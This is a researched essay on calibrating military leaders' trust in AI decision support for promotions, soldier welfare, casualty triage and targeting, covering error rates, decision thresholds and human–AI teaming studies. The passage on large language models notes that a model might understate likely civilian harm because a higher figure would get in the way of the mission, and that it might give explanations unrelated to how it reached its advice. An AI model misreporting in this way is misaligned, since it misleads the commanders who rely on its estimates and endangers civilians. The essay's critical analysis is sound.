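# How far military leaders should trust AI analytics in decisions about people, including decisions about saving and taking lives

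## The decisions, the systems and how they err

Armed forces use software to advise commanders on a growing range of decisions, many of them about people. Staffs use it, or researchers are building it, to help judge whom to promote, whom to offer help, which of the wounded to treat first, and whom or what to attack. A computer system that advises a person who keeps the authority to decide is a decision-support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces these systems back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand. Newer ones increasingly rely on AI analytics, software that learns patterns from data and gives a leader a score, prediction, ranking or recommendation.

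AI analytics appeal to military leaders because sensors, reports and personnel files produce more information than any staff can read. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a study in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour job to 20 minutes. That speed is useful if the answer is right, but a wrong answer does far more harm in some decisions than in others.

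### Who decides, and how long they have

Career decisions are made slowly and documented in writing. In the United States, the civilian secretary of each service convenes a board to select officers for promotion. Under the U.S. Code's *Composition of selection boards*, the board has at least five members. According to *Promotion Boards*, a digest of the rules by the research organization RAND, members must come from the same service as the candidates and hold a higher grade. The secretary caps the number of promotions, and the board picks the candidates it finds best qualified. In the Marine Corps, eligible officers get at least 30 days' notice before a board meets.

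An officer whom the board passes over has some recourse. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the secretary must convene a special selection board if an administrative error kept the original board from considering the officer. The secretary may convene one if the original board broke the law, made a material error of fact or lacked material information. The special board compares the officer's corrected record with a sample of records from that year's successful and unsuccessful candidates. If it recommends promotion and the President approves, the officer gets the same date of rank, pay and seniority as if the first board had recommended the promotion. Federal courts can review both a refusal to convene a special board and the board's actions. A bad promotion decision is therefore reversible, at least on paper. But the service can take six months over an application, and six more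 once a board has met, before the law treats the lack of a decision as a refusal, and no board can give back the command an officer would have held in the meantime. The officer must also show what went wrong, which is hard when the error involves a score that nobody can explain.

Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*, reports that the Army's Human Resources Command, which handles these files, had approved AI agents from the software company Salesforce, according to the company. The agents are for administrative work, which is far removed from selecting officers for promotion to major.

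Clinicians make most decisions about the health of service members, and unit commanders make some, such as whether to send a soldier to a clinician. They often have days or weeks to decide, usually about whether to offer a call, an interview or an appointment. An unneeded offer is easy to withdraw, although it may not be harmless to a soldier who fears for their career. Missing someone who needs help can end in a death. Software already plays a part in such work for veterans on a large scale. *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 215 of its AI uses as high-impact.

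After an attack or an accident, medics and surgeons have minutes, or at best hours, to decide whom to treat first. They can re-sort the casualties as conditions change and correct an early mistake as long as the patient is alive, but nobody has time to appeal. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a program called In the Moment to help people make these choices. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) counts it among many military decision aids now in development around the world.

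A commander decides whether to attack, with advice from intelligence analysts and, in US forces, a military lawyer. The time available varies more for this decision than for any other. According to Holland Michel, a planned strike allows weeks or months, a target that appears during operations much less, and air defense only seconds. The commander can call off an attack until the weapon can no longer be recalled. Those killed, who may include civilians, have no hearing before the attack, and nothing can remedy a mistake once they are dead. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires the attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The ICRC holds that people must make that judgment and that no technical indicator can replace it. Whether they will have time to do so is disputed. At a hearing in Washington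 in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### From data to decision

To build a newer decision-support system, developers collect records of past cases with known outcomes, such as the medical files of soldiers who did and did not later fall ill. A training procedure then adjusts the many numbers in a mathematical function, called a model, to fit its outputs to those outcomes as closely as possible. Given a new person's file, the model produces a score, often a probability. Someone sets a decision threshold, the probability above which a leader means to act. The system then flags everyone above it, ranks people by score, or proposes a course of action. A person follows the advice, checks it or overrides it.

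People make choices at each of these steps, such as which records to use, which outcome to predict and where to set the threshold. A leader who uses the output relies on all of these choices, usually without knowing what they were.

Older systems are easier to follow. A tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed uses a formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Holland Michel contrasts this with learned models, which may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs. Many trained models do give the same output each time for the same input. The bigger problem is that a small change in the input can change the output in a way nobody foresaw, and no one can identify the rule responsible.

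*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how such a system might be used in targeting. Analysts ask it to find and rank targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts from nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move, and asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system returns an option that uses a munition with a larger blast radius, along with a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and the lawyer must then weigh the target's possible escape against the added danger to civilians.

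Holland Michel argues that a system does not decide anything, because a decision is a human act even when the human does exactly what the software proposed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways reply, in effect, that the software had already settled what the human would be choosing between. Both are right, because Holland Michel's point is about who is responsible and theirs is about who had influence. Suppose a personnel office used a score to cut 1,000 files to 200 before a promotion board met. The board would decide about the 200, but the other 800 officers would have lost their chance by delegation, which means letting a system's output take effect without a person deciding the individual case.

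The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (Directive 3000.09) calls for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies only to weapon systems, so it does not cover software that only recommends a target. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (formerly the Secretary of Defense) 90 days to issue an update. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover advice as well. They have a case, since the same image-recognition software can run on an analyst's screen or inside a missile. Holland Michel adds that when one system merges several stages of analysis, the person at the end may have nothing left to do except approve or refuse. If that person lacks the time or the means to check the system's output, the decision has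 in effect been delegated to the system.

### Three kinds of software

The label "AI" is a poor guide to how a system might fail. Wood and colleagues argue that the word covers so many military systems that a sound criticism of one may not apply to another at all. Three kinds of software matter most for decisions about people.

Statistical models work on records such as test scores, diagnoses, past postings and phone metadata, and they go wrong when the future does not resemble those records. Probasco and colleagues point out that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Models also need enough examples of the thing they predict. For an event such as a popular uprising, there may be a few hundred examples at most, even if there are millions of related social media posts. Human conduct is hard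 to predict in any case. Even weather forecasters, who have long records and understand the physics, can see only a week or so ahead.

Image-recognition systems sort pictures, or parts of pictures, by their likeness to labeled examples. They can fail when the setting changes. A model trained to spot flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The volume of training data can also be misleading. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of footage at the speed of cinema film. The comparison is a little unfair, because stills chosen for their variety carry more information than consecutive frames of film. But a commander would still want to know which vehicles, seasons and camouflage the frames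 showed.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can state falsehoods with complete assurance. They can also give a reason for a recommendation that fits what the user expects but has little to do with how the model arrived at it. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. They wrote in April 2025, and the models have improved greatly since, but improvement may make this fault harder to catch, because a reader who has found the last fifty summaries sound has little reason to check the next. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the risk of flattery, in which a model might understate the likely civilian harm because a higher figure would get in the way of the mission.

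Many products combine several kinds of AI. MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, runs image recognition on pictures and language software on text, and lets users ask questions in plain English. An error in one part can then cause errors in another. If the image software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the language software may write a clear paragraph about troop movements. A leader who asks only whether "the AI" is reliable won't find out which part to doubt. CSET, the Georgetown University center that published Probasco and colleagues' work, suggests asking instead what the system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how people and the system perform together.

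### How often a flag is right

Any system that flags cases can err in two ways. A false positive is a flag on a case that should not have one, such as a healthy soldier marked as at risk or a farmer marked as a fighter. A false negative is a failure to flag a case that should have been flagged. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite.

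The share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everyone examined. Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 people, or 100, are true cases, and a test catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. The test would produce 90 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, so about 8 percent of its flags would be right.

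| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The test flags 1,080 people and is right about 90 of them, or roughly 8 percent. More than nine flags in ten are wrong, from a test that many people would call 90 percent accurate. Written as a formula, with *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of true cases caught and *w* for the share of other people wrongly flagged:

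positive predictive value = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) ≈ 0.083

Most flags are wrong because healthy people far outnumber true cases. Ten percent of 9,900 healthy people is 990 wrong flags, while 90 percent of 100 true cases is only 90 correct ones. Catching all 100 true cases would barely help, since only about 9 percent of flags would be right. Wrongly flagging 1 percent of healthy people instead of 10 percent would raise that figure to about 48 percent. If 20 percent of the 10,000 people were true cases, flags from the same original test would be right about 69 percent of the time. A supplier's accuracy figure from one population is therefore no guide to another. Overall accuracy is misleading for rare events, because a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 percent of the people in the table.

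The test is still informative. A flag raises a person's chance of being a true case from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 12, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 900. The test's value depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a conversation with a counselor, reaching 90 people in trouble may justify 990 unnecessary conversations, provided the clinic has the staff. If it leads to an air strike, the same error rates would mean a massacre of 990 wrongly flagged people. Promotion poses a different problem, because no one can find out afterwards whether an officer the board turned down would have made a good colonel, so it may never be possible to complete such a table.

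A leader seldom sees the table and usually receives only a name, a score and perhaps a sentence of explanation, with anything from a few seconds to several months to act on them. Researchers call a person's trust calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task and conditions at hand. How much weight should a leader give the output, and what should that depend on?

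## What it means to trust a system the right amount

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely cited review, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's purpose when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could do harm. Reliance is what a person does with the system's advice, such as following, checking or overriding it. Trustworthiness is how well the system can do the job. An officer can trust a system but leave it switched off, or doubt it but follow it because there is no time to do anything else. Workload, self-confidence and the trouble of starting the software can all change reliance without changing trust. A headquarters that counts how often its staff accept recommendations is therefore measuring reliance. The count is only weak evidence of whether staff trust the system,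 and it can't show whether that trust is deserved.

Some scholars object to using the word "trust" for software, because trusting a person usually includes believing in that person's good will, and software has none. In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) still use the word, but their definition doesn't require the system to have motives. On their account, a commander trusts a system by expecting it to perform in a certain way. Trust still involves risk, since it is needed only where something can go wrong. They also point out that the commander is usually trusting the system's supplier, which does have motives.

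Lee and See list three grounds for trusting a system: its record, how it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. A leader may have good grounds of one kind and none of another. Software with an excellent record of predicting which officers will leave the service has no record of predicting which would make good colonels.

People can trust a system more than it deserves or less. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Balis and O'Neill warn that trusting too little can be as risky as trusting too much, so suspicion may not be a safe default for a commander.

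A system's average accuracy can be misleading because calibration depends on the task and the conditions. Suppose an image-recognition tool identifies trucks correctly 95 percent of the time in clear daylight and 60 percent of the time at dusk, and analysts use it equally often in both. Its average accuracy is about 78 percent. An analyst who trusts it at that level will trust it too little in clear daylight and too much at dusk. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for adjusting trust to each function of a system and each change in the situation.

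### How sure is sure enough

A leader whose trust is perfectly calibrated still has to decide what to do with a probability. The flags in the earlier example were right about 8 percent of the time. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let *p* be the probability that a case is a true one. Let *W* be the cost of acting wrongly, which means acting on a case that is not true. Let *M* be the cost of wrongly failing to act on a case that is. Both costs measure how much worse things turn out than if the leader had chosen correctly. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding back goes wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is the better choice when

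*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The rule comes from medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked it out in 1975 for doctors who must decide, without further tests, whether to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *M* and *H* with *W* gives the same formula. Only the ratio of *M* to *W* matters, so they can be measured in any unit, provided it is the same for both.

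| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly (*W*) | Cost of wrongly not acting (*M*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare check on a soldier | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Place on a promotion shortlist | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Strike on a suspected target | 19 | 1 | 95% |

The figures for harm are illustrative. In the first row, a missed welfare check is 49 times as bad as an unneeded one, because a miss may end in a death. In the second, shortlisting an officer who would do badly in the higher grade is exactly as bad as leaving out one who would do well. In the third, a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed one. Doctors' thresholds for acting also vary. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be nearly certain of a cancer before they start chemotherapy.

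The first and third rows can be applied to the earlier example, in which a test examined 10,000 people, caught 90 of 100 true cases and wrongly flagged 990 others. If the true cases are soldiers in danger, missing one soldier counts as much as 49 needless visits. The total harm is then 4,900 from checking on nobody (100 × 49), 9,900 from checking on everybody, and 1,480 from checking only on the people flagged (990 + 10 × 49), so the test is well worth following. If the true cases are enemy fighters, attacking one person wrongly counts as much as missing 19 fighters. The total harm is then 100 from attacking nobody and 18,820 from attacking everyone flagged (990 × 19 + 10), so the commander should hold fire.

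By the same rule, a commander who attacked on an 8 percent flag would be treating a wrongful attack as less than one-eleventh as bad as a missed target, even if he had never thought about it. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) describe a tendency in abstract discussions of the law to treat the certainty needed for an attack as a single threshold. Under the rule, one threshold would suit every strike only if a wrongful attack were always equally bad relative to a missed target.

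All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70 in 100 of the cases a system puts at 70 percent turn out to be true. Many systems report a "confidence" figure that is meant only to rank cases. Treating it as a probability can do serious harm near the top of the scale. Suppose a system gives 97 percent for a group of targets, but only 80 percent of them are real. The figure clears the 95 percent threshold, which is based on a wrong strike being 19 times as bad as missing a real target. But the expected harm from each strike is 0.2 × 19 = 3.8, compared with 0.8 from holding back.

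A single outcome cannot show whether a probability estimate was sound. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among some 2,000 national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and loses. He may have misjudged the odds or just been unlucky. Telling which would require a long run of similar forecasts, and few commanders fight enough similar battles to provide one.

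The estimate of probability must also stay separate from the estimate of harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm in both. A "threat score" can lead to that mistake if it combines the chance that a man is a fighter with the damage he could do if he were one, because the commander who reads it will then weigh the damage a second time.

### When to check again

Often a leader can also wait and look again. Checking is worth the wait when

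chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss from the error > cost of delay.

Suppose a commander is 97 percent sure of a target, which is above the threshold, and a second sensor would catch half of any mistakes. Using the values in the table, the check prevents an expected harm of 0.03 × 0.5 × 19 = 0.285. Losing a real target counts as a harm of 1, so the commander should wait unless the delay gives the target about a 29 percent or greater chance of escaping. The captain of a ship under missile attack faces far greater harm from delay and may be right to fire on weaker evidence.

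People forget that a check cannot prevent a mistake if it cannot change the decision, however thorough it is. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a stable hospital patient with HIV who may have tuberculosis. The doctors in one study would treat such a patient if the probability of tuberculosis was above about 80 percent. A rapid test is then useful only if the doctor's estimate before the test is between about 8 and 97 percent. Below 8 percent, even a positive result would leave the estimate under 80 percent, and above 97 percent, even a negative result would leave it over 80. De Rooij and colleagues add that even within that range, a test may not be worthwhile if it is costly or harmful. Similarly, a second review of a target only causes delay if headquarters will attack whatever the review finds.

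Running the same picture through the same software again will probably repeat a mistake rather than catch it. Some checks also overturn correct decisions, and that harm should be counted along with the delay from checking.

### Prediction and judgment

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgment as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In the threshold rule, the probability *p* is a prediction and *W* and *M* are judgments, so the machine estimates *p* and the leader weighs the errors. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. With more predictions, people have to decide what matters more often.

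DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), three US Air Force officers, take the division further in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. They split a choice into four steps: listing the options, listing each option's possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each is worth. They would give machines the first three, with occasional human help, and keep the fourth for commanders. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. Sinking one carrier without loss and sinking two carriers while losing two jets then both score 1,000. A commander who strongly prefers one of these results has written down the wrong numbers and should change them. This is an advantage of explicit values, because a commander who decides by feel may never notice the conflict.

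The scheme's second step has a weak point. For a pilot attacking a missile site, the officers list four results, which cover only whether she destroys it and whether she survives. The officers consider bystanders only when they turn to values. In a working system, a result that nobody had listed would have no probability and no value, so the commander could not weigh it. The steps that the officers would hand to the machine therefore already involve some judgment.

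DeWees and colleagues also think that commanders can set their values in advance and let systems act on them at machine speed. Goldfarb and Lindsay agree only where someone can define beforehand exactly when to take which action. They sort tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is easy to define. Logistics and administration meet both conditions, so they suit automation. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require judgments that are hard to define, so people and machines should work on them together. Strategy and command meet neither condition and should stay with people. The dangerous combination is a clearly defined goal with poor data, which in their example leads a system to identify the wrong target.

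Models have improved enormously since 2020, but they still have no records of battles that never took place, and an enemy can still change its behavior once it learns what the software looks for. Goldfarb and Lindsay have the better case for most decisions in war. The officers' proposal is better suited to narrow, repeated decisions, such as those in air defense, where people can debate the values long before the first alarm.

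### A person and a machine together

A leader who decides with the help of a machine's estimates may do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that unlike tasks could be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

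The average combines two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it can't, so they overrule good advice and follow bad advice. Following bad advice in this way is called automation bias.

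These results come from systems far weaker than today's. But if the pattern holds, it will matter more as AI improves, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. A person may still be needed to take responsibility for the decision or weigh its consequences, but a commander should not assume that involving a person makes the answer more accurate.

Later work gives some reason for hope. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the earlier analysis. In a typical experiment, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session and never learned whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants did learn this. When participants saw the AI's explanations but not the outcomes, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of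 the two alone, by 0.31. It did better by 0.30 when they saw both, although the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them may explain the result.

The finding is still plausible, but it poses a problem for armed forces because feedback on decisions about people can be slow. An analyst who counts trucks in a picture may get the right answer from a patrol the next day, while a promotion board waits years to see how even the officers it chose turn out. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

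Accuracy alone also doesn't make a system a useful adviser. A commander who answers yes-or-no questions about targets correctly 80 times in 100 might consult a system that is equally accurate. If the system makes exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because both learned from the same reports, it will agree with him every time, including the 20 times he is wrong. It would then make him more confident without correcting any of his mistakes.

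The suppliers' accuracy figures would not distinguish the other system from the first, but its mistakes are unrelated to the commander's. It agrees with him in 68 of 100 cases, and in 64 of those both are right, so an answer they share is correct about 94 percent of the time. The 32 cases where they disagree include 16 of the commander's 20 mistakes. Each is right in half of these cases, so disagreement alone doesn't establish who is right, but it does show the commander which cases need his attention. If a third source, also right 80 percent of the time and with unrelated mistakes, settled the 32 disputes, he would have about 90 correct answers in 100.

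*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) proves a more general version for people who do not know exactly how accurate their AI is. If the AI is at least somewhat informative, such a person can be sure of gaining from it when its errors are unrelated to their own or tend to go in the opposite direction. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is certain only when the person is inaccurate enough, and the AI informative enough, to make up for the overlap in their errors.

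Byun and Wilder then measured how closely the errors of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, matched those of people. On forecasting questions, its errors had a correlation of 0.96 with those of human forecasters, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. On predictions of the results of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. Even at −0.34, the combined forecast had only about 6 percent less error than the best forecast from the human predictions alone. Newer models may err differently, and civilian forecasting is very different from targeting. A military service that wants a useful second opinion from an AI system would have to compare the system's mistakes with those of its own staff.

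People also tend to miss the overlap between their own information and the AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a person who treats this shared information as if it were new. It shows that when the overlap is too great, the pair cannot outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. For example, if an analyst and a program have both drawn on the same intercepted phone call, their agreement still rests on one source.

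### Disputed costs

The threshold rule is only as good as its estimates of how bad each kind of error is, and experts can disagree about those. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculated thresholds for treating one form of tuberculosis are about 2 to 3 percent, while most doctors say they would not treat below 20 to 50 percent. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, adding money and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8 to 11.9 percent, but the professionals' intuitive threshold was 52.5 percent. They may have combined the numbers badly, or they may have felt that harm they cause is worse than harm they fail to prevent, which the formula leaves out unless someone adds it.

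The same doubt applies to commanders, with the added difficulty that the people harmed by errors seldom decide how much each error should count. A soldier who fears for his career may rate the harm of an unneeded welfare check well above 1, and a family living beside a suspected target would not accept 19 for a wrongful strike. If a leader writes the ratio down before seeing the score, others can at least challenge it. Disputes about the ratio do not always affect the decision, since a probability of 8 percent is too low for a strike under any ratio a commander could defend in public. At 97 percent, however, the strike goes ahead if a wrongful attack counts 19 times as heavily as a missed one, but not if it counts 99 times as heavily. Some duties may allow no trade-offs, in which case a rule that weighs one harm against another cannot represent them.

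## Trusting too much and trusting too little

Even when a headquarters knows how reliable a system is, its staff may follow the system's advice too often or too rarely. Psychologists call the first tendency automation bias, which includes both following bad advice and missing something because the machine gave no alert. They call the second algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that is right or more reliable than the alternative.

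Automation bias can lead an analyst to approve a strike on a farm truck because software labeled it a rocket launcher, which is an error of commission. The analyst can also make an error of omission by overlooking the real launcher two fields away because nothing on the screen marked it. Errors of omission are harder to catch because they leave no bad recommendation to examine afterwards. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights one building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The commander may study that building carefully and still never consider the others.

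### Why curing one error may not cure the other

Suppose a program contradicts an analyst 100 times and is right in 70 of those cases. If she always defers to it, she accepts 30 wrong answers (errors of commission) and rejects no correct ones. If a briefing on the dangers of AI then persuades her to defer only half the time, more or less at random, she accepts about 15 wrong answers but also rejects about 35 correct ones. Her errors of commission have halved, but her total errors have risen from 30 to about 50. To reduce both kinds of error, she would have to get better at telling when the program is right.

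Governments have concentrated on the risk of trusting AI too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points to a 2023 political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think trusting AI too little can do as much harm, and they cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If a staff misses a target because it distrusted good software, there may never be an inquiry.

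### Two accidents

Aversion can also lead to deadly action. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

That account is a little too simple. The US Navy's investigation found that the system had recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending, as an attacking aircraft might. If they misread the display, they did not consider the system's advice and reject it. Still, the ship had the correct information, and the crew acted on something else.

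During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense crews trusted automation too much. Their batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The crews accepted the wrong classifications, and their organization's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

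A simple lesson drawn from either accident would have been bad advice in the other. Trusting the display might have saved Flight 655, but that is roughly what the Patriot crews did. The organization also played a part in the Patriot case. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an operator who trusts a system too much from one whose standing procedures require too much trust. When the procedures are the problem, the senior officers who set them are at fault, and retraining the operator would not fix it.

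### The West Point experiment

Accidents show that an error can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does. To measure that, researchers need many decisions with known right answers. Kahn and colleagues collected such decisions in May 2025 from 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians had all attended university, and none was over 25.

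Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

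The study measured the two errors using the AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer when advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Wrong advice followed, as a share of wrong advice only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

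The second and fourth rows both measure how often people followed wrong advice, but with different denominators. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 rounds, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both figures. The researchers also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, which made little further difference. In the adjusted figures, which are more useful to a commander, cadets followed the AI about one time in 12 when it was wrong, and civilians between one time in six and one in five. The uncertainty ranges, 4 to 12 percent for cadets and 15 to 21 percent for civilians, do not overlap.

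In the third row, the cadets seem no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues, who had predicted that they would be better, conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. The counts give some reason to doubt that conclusion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 44 percent of rounds, so 236 cadets would have had about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The table has 516, so it seems to include all of these rounds, even those in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet whose correct first answer matched the AI's, and who kept it, would then count as averse to algorithms.

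The effect could be large, because the two groups differed in skill. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent, barely better than chance. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, and half of the advice was right, the cadets would have accepted about half of the corrections they needed and the civilians only about a fifth. Time pressure probably lowered the real scores, so these are not estimates of what happened. But they show that the groups could have differed greatly despite nearly identical totals, and that the cadets may have been better at avoiding both errors. The example of the analyst shows that one error can occur without the other, but it is less clear whether that happened at West Point.

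The finding about wrong advice is more robust, although its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped but say they cannot prove it. The gap between the groups remained after they adjusted for knowledge of AI, so such knowledge, at least as measured by a short questionnaire, does not explain it. Other differences between the groups might. West Point selects its students, and the cadets received a small course bonus for taking part. They also answered in 2025, after chatbots had become common, while the civilians answered in 2022.

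The task also differed from command in that the participants were cadets, most in their early twenties, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The design could not detect errors of omission, because participants always answered before any advice arrived and could not revise their answer if none came. A person may also keep a first answer because they are sure of what they saw, rather than because they distrust algorithms.

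### When people give way

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference to AI. In the first of its two experiments, 135 people acted as drone operators. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked as showing enemies and half as showing civilians. One image then reappeared unmarked, and the participant had to say which it had been. A humanlike robot, which had described itself as fallible, agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

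When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In 62 percent of these cases, their choice about firing was also the opposite of the one their first answer implied. According to UC Merced's *Study*, the researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and follow-up interviews indicated that they took the decisions seriously.

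Participants were somewhat selective in deferring to the robot, giving up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Their accuracy therefore stayed above the roughly 46 percent it would have fallen to if they had reversed 58 percent of their answers without regard to which were wrong. Those who held out against the robot had also been more confident to begin with, averaging 66 on a scale of 100, compared with 49 among those who gave way.

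Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. One could say in the participants' defense that they could not tell the robot was guessing, since nobody told them whether any answer was right. It is not foolish for an unsure person to listen to a partner who seems competent. But officers at a headquarters may be in much the same position when they receive a new system whose answers sound confident and which has no local record. They may wait a long time to learn whether it was right.

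Australian officer cadets did almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 cadets control of a simulated remote gun and showed each 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon, a phone or a camera came near friendly troops. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had on-screen labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

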